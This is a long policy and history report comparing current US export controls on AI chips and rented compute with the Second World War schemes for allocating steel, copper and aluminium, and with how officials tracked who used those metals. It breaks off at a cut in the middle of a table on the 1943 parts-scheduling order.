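# Tracking how allocated AI compute is used by large and small buyers

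## What it takes to know how an allocated supply is used

Governments ration industrial inputs when supply falls short of demand, most often in wartime, and they restrict or attach conditions to the sale of some goods when they fear what buyers might do with them. Under either policy, officials need a way to find out who ended up with the goods and for what purpose. In the Second World War, governments rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. In November 2026, it extended the restrictions to some of the computing power, or "compute", that data centres abroad rent out.

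### Priority, allocation, condition and report

Four powers tend to run together in accounts of rationing, though a government can use each without the others.

A priority rating determines which order a supplier fills first. Under current American defence rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling*, a supplier must put a "rated" order ahead of an unrated one if it could not otherwise deliver the rated order on time, even when the goods are ready for another customer. A rating does not limit how much the favoured buyer may take. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution*, a wartime article for naval officers, described the ratings as "entirely qualitative and not quantitative". Buyers pressed for better ratings and got them, so officials had to split the A-1 grade into A-1-a, A-1-b and so on, and later add AA-1 and AA-2. If a mill can roll 100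 tonnes and the top-rated orders total 150, the rating cannot determine which of those orders to fill.

Allocation divides the quantity itself, with so many tonnes going to ships and so many to railways. Each recipient gets an allotment, which *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines as the maximum quantity authorised for a specific use. The shares can now add up to the supply. But an allotment only limits what a firm may receive, and the firm may not need all of it. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) warned that allotments worked out from lists of parts tend to leave large stocks idle with recipients unless someone also controls inventories.

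A conditional allocation order is an order or licence that grants a supply only while the recipient keeps to conditions on its use. Early American orders on aluminium barred manufacturers from using it in refrigerator trays, however much of the metal they had. The November 2026 rule on remote access (the use of chips over a network, without possessing them) sets a condition that can apply for years after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new permission if the use of their computing capacity changes.

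A reporting duty gives the authority information but no direct control. Under the same November rule, for example, shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries now need a licence. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

These powers require very different amounts of knowledge. To rank an order, an official needs to know what the buyer says it is for. To divide a supply, the official needs quantities from everyone who wants a share. Attaching a condition requires the most knowledge, because someone has to know what the recipient is doing for as long as the condition lasts. A government that attaches conditions without arranging to find this out is relying on the buyer's word.

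### Where an authority can look

The seller's records are the easiest place to start, since a few producers usually supply many buyers. American officials tried this early in the war by asking the makers of aluminium, copper and nickel to list the orders on their books. The lists gave quantities and destinations but very little about purpose. Orders reached the producers through long chains of subcontractors, and the U.S. Naval Institute's account mentions one raw-material contract that was the sixty-fourth subcontract in its chain. Even an order that officials could trace to a destroyer might be for fire-control equipment or for a decorative fitting. When a manufacturer made aluminium into standard parts, nobody yet knew whether they would end up in a patrol plane or a washing machine. Because officials could not tell essential orders from inessential ones, they had to cut all of them equally.

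Buyers know more than officials do about how much of a material they need, and when and where they need it, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. The U.S. Naval Institute treated inflated figures as a weakness of any report from industry, one that only government staff in the field could fully overcome. Even honest buyers could mislead officials, because many firms kept no separate records for military and civilian work, and some did not know that the parts they made were going into weapons. One wartime scheme brought in about 30,000 reports a quarter, and the time officials needed to understand and process them was perhaps its most serious limitation.

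Inspectors can check both kinds of paperwork by examining the item itself. They can count the bars in a warehouse and compare the count with the return the firm filed. But a visit covers one site on one day, costs far more than a form, and works only if the authority already knows where to go. It also shows what the item is used for only if that use leaves a physical trace, as when a shipyard welds steel into a hull.

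### Why a chip is unlike a tonne of steel

A chip leaves no such trace, because it stays in its rack while its user and task change, sometimes from one hour to the next. Operators can split one NVIDIA H100, a widely used chip, into as many as seven separate instances and reconfigure them as the work changes. An inspector who finds all the chips in the right building has learned little about who is using them.

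The buyer of a chip is often not its end user. OpenAI rents its computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic rents from Google, among others, though Google also has its own AI laboratory. A list of chip purchases would put all this capacity under the names of the companies that rent it out. Export records also used to stop at the buyer, because providing computational capacity was not subject to the export rules under earlier official guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

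It is even harder to determine what the compute is used for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to separate the chips Meta uses for advanced AI from those that run its advertising systems, and concluded that the distinction is not clear-cut. It is also debatable which company counts as the user when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers.

In other respects chips are much easier to follow than metal. A chip remains one countable object for its whole working life, whereas metal can be melted down and made into something else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute practical to govern. Large installations are detectable because they hold thousands of chips and use a lot of power. A supplier can exclude a customer from hardware, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.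 Computing power is quantifiable. Finally, a small number of firms dominate several key steps of production, so an authority that wants sellers' records has few sellers to ask.

Their claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" holds better for capacity than for use. Even for capacity, outsiders can place OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users in the world, only within a wide range. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 as equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and it had the company's own disclosure of its electrical capacity to work from. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts, since a leaked estimate of its electrical capacity implies about three-quarters of OpenAI's total, while its reported spending on cloud computing was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's.

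Sastry and colleagues list several tools for what they call visibility. Developers and cloud companies could report the computing power used in training. An international registry could record who holds which chips, though even a complete one would not show how they are used. Workload monitoring designed to protect privacy could give some evidence of that use.

### Counting chips: TPP and H100-equivalents

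American export rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the Bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

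MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The chip's data sheet usually lists 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

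NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which describes the chips in the university's own cluster, explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut for matrices that contain many zeros, and that the figures without it are half as large. The export rule uses the figure without sparsity, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of 15,832, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

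Some thresholds apply to a single chip. The main control begins at a TPP of 4,800, and one H100 has more than three times that. Under the terms that Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set in January 2026, officials consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that their memory bandwidth is also below a limit. The H100's TPP of about 15,800 is under that ceiling. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same logic die, and the Institute for Progress describes it as essentially an H100 with more memory. Other thresholds apply to the combined TPP of all chips. The November 2026 rule depends on access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, and at 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to exceed that total.

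Outside legal contexts, analysts more often measure compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 runs at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100.

Both units measure a chip's peak performance. An idle chip has the same TPP as a busy one. TPP also does not account for the H200's larger memory, which makes that chip better than the H100 at running trained models.

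### Twenty large buyers and five thousand small ones

The work of tracking depends heavily on how a supply is spread among its buyers. Suppose an authority has allocated one million H100s. Twenty large buyers hold 80 per cent of them, or 40,000 each, and 5,000 small buyers hold the remaining 200,000, or 40 each. Every buyer must file a report each quarter, and an inspector visits each buyer once a year.

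Adding a small-order exemption would free purchases below a set size from some or all permission and reporting duties. Here, the exemption covers any buyer with fewer than 100 chips. The table bases the time spent on forms on BIS's official estimate of 29.4 minutes for an export licence application, but a real report on chip use would probably take longer.

| Invented example, per year | Every buyer reports | Buyers under 100 chips exempt |
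|---|---|---|
| Buyers that report | 5,020 | 20 |
| Reports | 20,080 | 80 |
| Share of supply covered | 100% | 80% |
| Inspection visits | 5,020 | 20 |
| Hours spent on forms | about 9,840 | about 39 |

Covering the last fifth of the supply takes more than 99 per cent of the reports and visits. One visit to a large buyer checks as many chips as a thousand visits to small ones. The burden of tracking small buyers helps explain why the War Production Board freed small orders and small enterprises from many of the detailed controls it kept for large producers, as its *War Production in 1944* (1945) records. Small firms also cope worse with complicated rules. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) that many of them would either not know whether they were complying with the chip controls or would refuse legitimate sales out of caution. BIS rejected the charge that only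 a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it simplified the calculation.

Sampling is a compromise. Suppose that inspectors visit a random 250 of the 5,000 small buyers each year, and that 50 of the 5,000 are engaged in diversion, the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user or use. If a visit always exposes diversion, the inspectors have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one offender and should expect to catch two or three. That is enough to show that diversion is happening and to estimate how common it is, but more than 45 offenders would remain undetected.

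Whether to exempt small users depends on the authority's aim. If the aim is to stretch a scarce metal, a wasted tonne does the same harm in any factory, and exempting small users does little harm. A user's size is a poorer guide to whom to monitor when the authority wants to prevent a dangerous use. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy, but concede that some small-scale uses, such as specialised military AI, could pose major risks and would need other remedies.

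An exemption also encourages structuring, which means splitting a large purchase or rental into small ones to stay below a threshold. In the invented example, one large buyer could spread its 40,000 chips over 405 companies, none with more than 99. The number of reporting buyers would fall from 20 to 19 and coverage from 80 to 76 per cent, even if every remaining report were accurate. If five large buyers did this, coverage would fall to 60 per cent.

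If the threshold were lowered to ten chips, the same buyer would need 4,445 companies, which would be a nuisance. But all 5,000 honest small buyers would also have to report, which would eliminate the saving that justified the exemption.

The sellers' totals are more promising. When the first large buyer splits up, sales to exempt customers rise from 200,000 chips to 240,000, and an authority that collects those totals can notice the jump without reports from small buyers. Finding out who is behind it requires a know-your-customer check, in which the seller must establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. These checks can show which customers belong together. Small buyers can then remain exempt from reporting while sellers still record their identity, and the authority can apply the threshold to the whole group of related companies. The November 2026 rule similarly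 counts computing power across linked data centres as well as within one site.

Rentals make a customer's total compute harder to add up, because the chips can come from different providers. A customer who rents 90 chips from each of ten unconnected providers is using 900, but each provider's records show only 90.

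## The Production Requirements Plan: every large American plant reports to Washington, 1941 to 1942

In 1941 an American factory bought metal much as that customer rents chips, from several suppliers, each of which saw only the orders placed with it. Because priority ratings were failing, officials in Washington turned to the Production Requirements Plan. Each large plant reported all the scarce materials it needed in a single statement, and the government used those statements to divide the supply.

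### Ratings with no metal behind them

Army and Navy officers rated each contract they placed, using a list that ranked military goods by importance. The contractor passed the rating to its suppliers, who passed it to theirs, until it reached a mill or smelter. An officer had to certify that the contractor was not asking for more material than the job required, but no one had to certify that there was enough metal to fill the order.

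Civilian officials also issued ratings. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) shows that by mid-December 1941, shortly before the War Production Board took over the office's work, the A grades covered freight cars, farm machinery, insecticides and repair parts for lifts as well as weapons.

The effect was clearest in copper. In November 1941, orders rated A-1 to A-10 took 97.5 per cent of the copper that officials were allocating. The office applied that rate to 1942, when it expected a record supply of 1,752,000 short tons. Rated orders would take 1,708,000 tons and leave 44,000 for everyone else. The country had used 1,002,000 tons in 1940. The estimate overstates the loss to civilians because many A-rated orders were for civilian essentials, but it also leaves out the extra demand of a full war programme.

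That demand soon exceeded what the country could produce. In January 1942 the War Production Board totaled the armed services' plans for the year at about $60 billion, against an estimated feasible level of $40 billion, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime administration. Time magazine reported that essential uses of steel amounted to 117 per cent of American capacity.

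A top rating was little help when so many orders had one. A manufacturer with more AA-1 orders for parts than it could fill had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships that would not launch for a year while an urgent Army order waited. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because they had run out of materials. Reed, Dickson and Hodge (1984) concluded in *Resource Management*, a review for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that in general simple priority systems can cope with mild shortages but major shortages quickly overwhelm them.

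The Office of Production Management had already conceded that ratings alone could no longer always control the flow of materials. It wanted to allocate specific amounts of material to specific uses, so it needed figures on each company's requirements. But a manufacturer that needed help with a civilian order usually applied on Form PD-1, which covered one purchase for one purpose. Officials handled several thousand of these forms a day without ever seeing a plant's total needs.

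### One statement for each plant

The new plan took the place of a similar scheme that had been on trial for six months. In its developed form it had four steps:

1. The plant filled in Form PD-25A for the coming quarter. It listed the scarce materials it needed, its past consumption, its stocks, the rated orders on its books and the output it proposed.
2. The War Production Board added up the statements to get the total demand for each material.
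3. The board's Requirements Committee and its vice chairman for programmes divided the supply in the light of the whole war programme. The division went down to individual plants and allowed for their stocks.
4. The board sent a copy of the form back to the plant, marked with the ratings it could use and the amounts it could buy with them.

Suppose a valve maker expects to use 90 tons of copper next quarter. It holds 50 tons and wants to have 20 left at the end, so it needs to buy 60. If it asks for 90, an official can see from the same sheet that the extra 30 tons would go into storage. Under the rating system, the plant could have spread its orders over three suppliers, none of whom knew about the 50 tons.

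The plan also restricted how firms passed ratings to one another, under rules printed in the Federal Register (1942), the government's official gazette, for 21 November. A plant in the plan could generally use only the ratings on its own certificate, as the returned form was called, and only for the amounts listed. It could no longer pass a customer's rating on to its suppliers, with a few exceptions such as the emergency grade AAA.

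The statements were better evidence of how much material a plant needed than of what the material was ultimately for. Officials could see what a plant made and how its orders were rated. But a valve maker might supply shipyards, rubber factories and farm-machinery works, and its total need for copper did not show how much went to each.

### Who had to report, and from when

By November 1942, a plant had to file if it received, or drew from its stocks, $5,000 or more of listed metals in a quarter. It had to count its most recent quarter and its forecasts for the current and next quarters. Branches that operated separately and kept their own stocks counted as separate plants.

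The exemptions were broad, covering transport, power and water companies, quarries, the oil industry, communications, on-site construction, and government bodies that did not manufacture anything. Wholesalers, warehouses and scrap dealers were also exempt if they sold materials without processing them, so the plan's returns did not include their stocks. Smaller manufacturers could join if the board agreed. One reason to do so was that a plant in the plan applied for help once every three months instead of for each purchase.

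*Full Tide of War* says about 10,000 larger war contractors were required to take part in the plan. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a wartime scheme, very probably the same one, that brought in about 30,000 reports a quarter. Volunteers and companies with several reporting plants could explain much of the gap between the two figures.

Official sources do not fully agree on when filing became compulsory. *Full Tide of War* dates the plan's experimental use from December 1941 and its compulsory use from October 1942. But the War Production Board had a formal regulation in place by June. *Priorities regulation 11, as amended June 22, 1942* (1942) was already a revised version, and the Federal Register of 30 June lists an interpretation of the plan for metal refiners and smelters. An account that dates compulsion to the middle of the year is probably based on that regulation. October is the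 better date for the compulsory system in operation. It opened the fourth quarter, for which the November rules still allowed an interim procedure until a plant's certificate arrived.

### Small firms and the report to the Senate

A plant below the $5,000 line could apply for one purchase at a time on Form PD-1. For repairs and operating supplies, it could claim an A-10 rating itself by writing on the order that it understood the rules. Neither the plant nor the government had to handle an application, but this relied on the buyer's honesty. In May 1942 the Federal Register published a suspension order against a company that had claimed the rating for materials that were neither repair nor operating supplies.

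In November 1941 the Senate asked what the government was doing for small businesses hurt by priorities. The Office of Production Management's report, which the War Production Board sent to the Senate on 2 February 1942, contains much evidence of hardship. Local employment offices were filing more than 500 forms a week on companies that had laid off workers, or expected to, because of shortages and priority orders. An Illinois stove company, the most important employer in its community, cut its workforce from 1,500 to 800 between April and September 1941. Officials examined the finances of several hundred subcontractors on defence work and judged that 40 per cent had credit too weak for ordinary bank loans.

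Small buyers had little influence over suppliers, who did not want to antagonise big peacetime customers. Some did not know what they were entitled to. A Vermont furniture company was about to lay off 122 people because it could not get steel knives for a machine. Officials told the company that it already had the right to an A-10 rating for the knives, and it had them a week after the first report of trouble. The office wrote that it had handled numerous other cases in the same way.

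The office protected small firms mainly by cutting their production less. Under its order on domestic laundry equipment, the largest manufacturers could produce 80 per cent of their earlier average sales and the smallest 100 per cent. The War Production Board later went further with stoves. According to *Time*, it allowed only the 250-odd plants of companies with annual sales of $2 million or less to continue normal production after 31 July, and directed 92 larger plants to war work.

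The report also announced two procedures for firms that needed metal. Under the Limited-Allotment Plan, officials would set aside a small pool of scarce materials each month for hardship cases. They would favour applicants who could keep many people employed with little metal, and would refuse firms whose only argument was that they were small. Some officials had wanted more than this. An earlier proposal would have reserved enough material to keep small businesses operating, but the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, which set policy at the time, did not accept it in detail and approved a scheme for hardship cases.

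The second procedure was a shorter version of the Production Requirements Plan form for small metalworking firms. The office thought it still had to check these firms, because together they used many millions of dollars' worth of material. It planned to use extra analysts to review their products and stocks much as it did for large plants.

Both procedures were still only planned when the office wrote its report. The office was also describing its own efforts, mostly through cases in which it had helped, so the report is much better evidence that the hardship existed than that the remedies worked.

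### Was the plan unworkable?

The reports from large plants revealed large excess stocks. *Full Tide of War* says the reports helped production "in many quarters" but gives no tonnage.

A much smaller scheme suggests that officials could use such returns to find and reduce excess use if they had time to read them. Just over a hundred users of calcium-silicon, an alloy for cleaning steel, filed a monthly form on their stocks, their orders and the product they were making. Officials kept a balance sheet for each user and wrote to about a quarter of them, who seemed to be using more than they needed. The Office of Production Management estimated that the scheme saved 80,000 pounds of the alloy a month.

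The Production Requirements Plan covered thousands of plants and many materials, so the work was on a much larger scale. Some large industrialists, along with the Army Service Forces and other main users, attacked the plan as administratively unworkable.

The number of forms is a weak explanation. Even 30,000 returns a quarter come to only 120,000 a year, and PD-1 applications arriving at 2,000 a day would reach that total in sixty working days. But a plan return took much longer to analyse, and plants still had other forms to fill in. The November 1942 rules on aluminium generally required a customer to tell its supplier the exact part, the product and the end use nearly two months before the month of delivery. Holders of aluminium also filed a separate stock report each quarter. Paperwork was also a problem for schemes that did not rely on one return per plant. In 1943 the board had contractors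 pass their needs for components down the chain of suppliers, but in February 1944 it had to simplify the procedure because the paperwork and time required had made it unworkable.

The complaint about delay is better supported. Plants had to file for the first quarter of 1943 by 25 October 1942, which meant forecasting their needs more than five months ahead. Military plans changed faster than that. The aircraft programme for 1943 went through ten schedules. In mid-November, halfway through the fourth quarter, the rules still had to provide for plants waiting for their fourth-quarter certificates.

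There is less evidence that plants filed false returns. *Full Tide of War* documents exaggeration mostly by military supply officers, who ordered too much and wanted it too early. Reviewers found steel in some shipyards that could not go into a ship for 18 months, at a time when the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. A plant could report its orders honestly and still pass on inflated demand, because the contracts themselves were inflated. The planners' total for 1943 was $115 billion, which the board's own Planning Committee judged impossible. Better returns could not have brought that programme within the available supply.

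The plan's design made the problem hard to correct centrally. If the committee cut tank production by a fifth, officials had to work out which plants made parts for tanks and how much metal to take from each. The Army already knew its main tank contractors, and those contractors knew their suppliers.

But the Army also had an interest in the answer. Under the plan, the War Production Board sent permission to buy directly to each plant, so the armed services lost much of their control over who received metal. They wanted a fixed percentage of each material to distribute among their own contractors. *Full Tide of War* treats the end of the plan as one of several episodes in which military leaders, having failed to win outright control of the economy, tried to get it another way. The book is openly critical of the military, so its account of motives needs some caution.

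The timing makes the struggle over control the likeliest reason the War Production Board gave up the Production Requirements Plan so soon. Ferdinand Eberstadt became the board's vice chairman for programmes and materials in the third week of September 1942 and immediately began work on a replacement. On 2 November, when compulsory reporting had been in operation for about a month, the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which passed allotments down the chain of contracts. The delays and the missing link to end use were real faults, but the board chose a successor before the compulsory plan had run for a full quarter.

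## The Controlled Materials Plan: allotments passed down the chain of contracts, 1943 to 1945

The Controlled Materials Plan moved most decisions about individual factories out of Washington. The War Production Board divided the scarce metals among a few government bodies, which gave shares to their main contractors. The contractors passed part of each share to their suppliers along with their orders. Each order for metal carried a number showing which programme it was for, which linked a mill's shipment to a finished ship or tank. The reports from large plants had never provided that link.

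Ferdinand Eberstadt assembled the plan from rival proposals. The board's steel committee had returned from England in September 1942 recommending the British system of steel allocation. A group of car-industry engineers wanted to give each main contractor warrants for the materials its contracts required. The armed services still wanted a fixed percentage of every metal. According to *Full Tide of War*, Eberstadt brought these groups and some British advisers together behind locked doors and produced a compromise. The board announced it on 2 November 1942, ran it on a trial basis from April 1943 and made it compulsory in July.

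The long wait gave industry time to prepare for the paperwork, but the board struggled to find staff. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reports that Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost exclusively with staffing, because few people who knew materials control would move to Washington full time. The board opened schools to train its own officials, military staff and businessmen. The old plan also continued for some plants. The War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943), an index of the rules in force that June, lists special rules for plants still in the old plan during the second quarter.

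### Three metals, seven agencies

The old plan had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals. The new one controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, and the board left other materials under priority ratings. Eberstadt expected that limiting these three would also limit demand in the rest of the economy. If the Navy had steel for only 20 destroyers, it had no reason to seek paint, glass and labour for 30.

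The War Production Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (1942) names the first seven claimant agencies, the government bodies that asked for metal on behalf of the producers they were responsible for. They were the War Department, the Navy Department, the Maritime Commission, a unit that scheduled aircraft production, the Office of Lend-Lease Administration, the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supply. There were later twelve. The procedure had five steps:

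1. Each agency worked out how much of each metal its programmes needed and sent the totals to the board.
2. The board compared the totals with the expected supply, and its Requirements Committee set a monthly allotment for each agency.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors, or "prime consumers".
4. A prime consumer kept the metal it needed and passed the rest of its allotment to subcontractors, or "secondary consumers", who could do the same.
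5. Whoever actually needed metal ordered it from a mill and quoted the allotment number. The mill filled the order and reported its shipments to the board.

Because of the third step, officials who reduced the steel allotment for tanks no longer had to find every plant that made tank parts. The Army decided which tank contracts to cut, and the contractors then gave less steel to their own suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the plan a retreat from detailed central planning. That is fair in the sense that the board kept few decisions, though these still determined how much metal each agency could have.

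### Following 12,000 tonnes of steel

Suppose the board allots the Navy 500,000 tonnes of carbon steel for one quarter, and the Navy gives 12,000 tonnes of it to a shipyard building destroyers. The yard buys its deckhouses from another company, which buys the watertight doors from a third.

| Invented example, tonnes | Allotment received | Passed on | Ordered from mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 12,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
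| Deckhouse maker | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Door maker | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Each row has to balance, and the last column adds up to the 12,000 tonnes that the Navy gave the yard. If the door maker needs 700 tonnes, the deckhouse maker has to give up 100 tonnes of its own or ask the yard for more, and the yard may have to ask the Navy. Nobody in the chain can meet a shortage by writing a higher priority on the order, the way contractors did under the ratings.

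The board promised in its instructions "appropriate accounting so that no Agency can overdraw its allotment". This was manageable at the top, where there were only seven accounts, but further down it depended on the ledgers of thousands of private companies. Suppose the shipyard passes on 3,500 tonnes and still orders 9,000 for itself. The mills will ship 12,500 tonnes against an allotment of 12,000. The extra 500 tonnes might not show up in the mills' reports, because other Navy contractors will probably leave some of their allotments unused. If 5 per cent of the Navy's steel goes unclaimed, those 25,000 tonnes would offset the same excess at fifty shipyards. An inspector has to compare the shipyard's books with the figure the Navy gave it to find the excess.

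### How much steel is in a destroyer?

The board required a bill of materials for each product, listing the metal needed to make one complete item. The main contractor had to compile it, getting the figures for bought-in parts from its suppliers. The agency then multiplied these amounts by the number of items in its programme to calculate how much metal to claim.

The bill gave two weights for each material. Net weight was the metal in the finished product. Gross weight was the metal the mill shipped, including what the factory would cut away, spoil or reject. If a watertight door weighs 160 kilograms and takes 200 kilograms of plate, 3,000 doors need 600 tonnes gross and contain 480 tonnes net. An official who sees another company claim 260 kilograms for the same door can ask why it wastes so much more. The board let contractors send the net weights later to avoid delaying the claim, so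 this check could come after the agency had asked for the metal.

The board also asked for lead times, the number of months between the delivery of a material to the factory and the acceptance of the finished item. If a ship was due in December and its plate had a lead time of five months, the yard needed the plate in July. Officials could question a claim for delivery in January before the mill shipped anything. Early orders like this had left steel idle in shipyards.

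Engineers had to work through every part of a product to compile a full bill, so the board allowed some shortcuts. Models that differed only in minor details could share one "prototype" bill, and contractors could accept prototype bills for small bought-in assemblies that used little metal. But the contractor had to send a revision whenever a design change substantially altered its monthly need for any material.

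The old plant returns had covered stocks, but a bill of materials did not, so the new plan needed separate rules for them. An accurate bill for a destroyer would not show that the shipyard already held a year's supply of plate.

### Class A, Class B and the wooden desk

The shipyard in the example had one supplier of deckhouses, but it would also have needed bearings, electric motors and batteries, whose makers sold to customers all over the economy. If a bearing factory had 4,000 customers, the chain of allotments would require each of them to send it a tiny allotment of steel, with numbers for dozens of programmes. The factory would have to add up all 4,000 allotments before it could order any steel bar.

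The board listed goods of this kind as Class B products. Any other product made from the controlled metals was Class A. A Class A manufacturer received its allotment from its customer. A Class B manufacturer applied to the board on Form CMP-4B, with a separate application for each class of product, and received its allotment directly from the board.

The War Production Board's *Official CMP Class B Product List* of 21 December 1942 was the third version in seven weeks. It included bearings, motors, batteries, bicycles, bedsprings, industrial sewing machines and glue pots. The line between the classes was drawn partly for convenience. For internal combustion engines and tracked tractors, an agency could arrange with the board's industry division to make the allotment itself for a specific programme.

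The metal in Class B parts did not count towards the finished product's bill of materials, because the makers of those parts had already claimed it. A contractor had to list how many of some parts it needed and by what date, but could leave others off. So the Navy could know that its destroyers needed 800 motors, while the copper for them came out of the motor maker's allotment. This spared thousands of customers from handling fractions of a tonne, but it meant that the allotment number no longer tied a particular load of copper to a ship.

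The War Production Board's *Products and Priorities* (1945) used a wooden desk to explain which products belonged in Class B. A desk joined with steel wire nails was a Class B product because the board treated wire nails as a controlled material. A desk made with screws and no other controlled metal was outside Class B, because screws were themselves a Class B product and their maker had already accounted for the steel. The rule prevented double counting, but a furniture company had to know it to classify its desks correctly. Firms looked up their products in a 66-page alphabetical index, which came out in a new edition every month.

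### Repairs, small orders and branch offices

Almost every business also needs metal that does not go into its products, such as pipe to fix a leaking boiler. These purchases were too small and too widespread to handle through the chain of contracts. CMP Regulation 5 let a firm authorise its own purchases of maintenance, repair and operating supplies, as the earlier A-10 rating had. The firm now did this by putting a rating and an allotment symbol on the order.

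The board repeatedly had to clarify what the procedure covered. In May 1943 it ruled that firms could use it for head offices, branch offices and salesrooms as well as factories. Government bodies had a parallel regulation. The same month, the board classed certain shoe wire as an operating supply so that footwear manufacturers could buy it under the procedure, although the wire presumably became part of the shoes. The ruling saved manufacturers an application for a minor material, but it blurred the line between running a factory and making its product. Only that line determined whether a firm could authorise a purchase itself or needed an allotment.

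A different arrangement helped firms that had to apply for individual priority ratings. From 1 May 1943 they filed at the nearest board office instead of in Washington, and regional offices could generally issue the rating if the purchase was worth $500 or less. Regional offices also decided many applications for construction projects costing under $10,000, though the rule excluded industrial buildings, housing and several other kinds of project. Firms below these limits still had to apply, but with 12 regional and 126 district offices, a small manufacturer had a much better chance of speaking to the official who would decide.

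The rules on stocks also made some allowance for small lots. CMP Regulation 2 limited how much controlled metal a firm could hold, but it came with a schedule of minimum quantities that firms could accept. Without that schedule, a workshop that needed very little of one kind of steel would have had trouble buying from a supplier with a larger minimum order.

Small-order provisions can let large companies with many branches obtain a lot of material without an allotment. Suppose a rule lets each buyer take five tonnes a quarter this way. A company with 30 branches can take five tonnes if the rule treats it as one buyer, and 150 if each branch counts separately. It doesn't have to falsify anything or set up new branches to do this. Stock limits raise the same difficulty, since one branch may be short of copper while another has a full warehouse.

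On 22 November 1943 the board issued a formal interpretation of how the inventory and small-order provisions affected separate operating units of the same company. *Products and Priorities* (1946), an index by the board's successor, the Civilian Production Administration, lists the interpretation's subject but not what the board decided. The question evidently had practical importance, since the board issued a further ruling in January 1944 on how the interpretation affected its limits on merchants' stocks of consumer goods, and the original was still in force two years later. Self-authorisation remained a problem after the war. When officials revived the plan during the Korean War, they again let small users authorise their own copper purchases, and had to tighten the procedure in January 1952, according to Plating's *Washington Orders* (1952).

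### Records, audits and a double set of books

The board could check a company's account of its metal against the mills' shipping reports, and its basic priorities regulation provided for records, audits and inspections at the companies. CMP Regulation 2 added a report on stocks, Form CMP-7, though the board exempted several groups of firms from the stock limits. West Coast can manufacturers, for example, were exempt between mid-April and the end of September 1943.

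Cheating under the plan was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The War Production Board could also issue a suspension order against a company without a criminal trial. Accused firms could put their case to a compliance commissioner, and the board cited this in its report for 1944 as evidence that it imposed penalties fairly.

It is unclear how often the board caught violators. Its June 1943 index has about five pages of suspension orders then in force, but the plan was only two months into its trial, so most of those orders probably dealt with breaches of the older priority rules. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the penalties but give no count of prosecutions.

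The breach that Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe in most detail took place inside the government. The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, which distributed extruded aluminium shapes to aircraft manufacturers, overstated its needs to the board to secure a larger allotment. The board allotted less than the office had requested. Under the plan, the office should then have cut aircraft production to match, but it did not enforce the cut. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take the story from a 1949 book by Novick, Anshen and Truppner, who said that the office kept a "double set of books". Reported needs matched actual production again after two quarters.

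The episode shows a weakness in putting the agencies at the top of the chain. An agency was supposed to supervise its contractors' use of metal, but it also wanted as many aircraft or ships as possible. The threat of a fine might deter a contractor, but it was of little use against an office that the Army and Navy relied on for their aircraft.

### Scheduling the parts

Controlling the three metals did not determine who received the finished parts. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still be unable to launch a ship because it lacked valves. Suppliers still filled orders for parts by priority rating, with the same poor results as in 1942.

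This shortage of parts helped end Eberstadt's career at the board. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, ran production at the board and Eberstadt ran materials, and both needed the same industry divisions. Wilson reportedly complained that the aluminium Eberstadt supplied came in sizes and shapes that manufacturers could not turn into the extrusions aircraft needed. In February 1943, before the plan Eberstadt had designed began to operate, the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, asked him to resign and put Wilson in charge of both jobs.

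On 26 February the board issued General Scheduling Order M-293, which sorted critical parts into groups and demanded more control for the scarcer ones:

| Group | What the board required |
|---|---|
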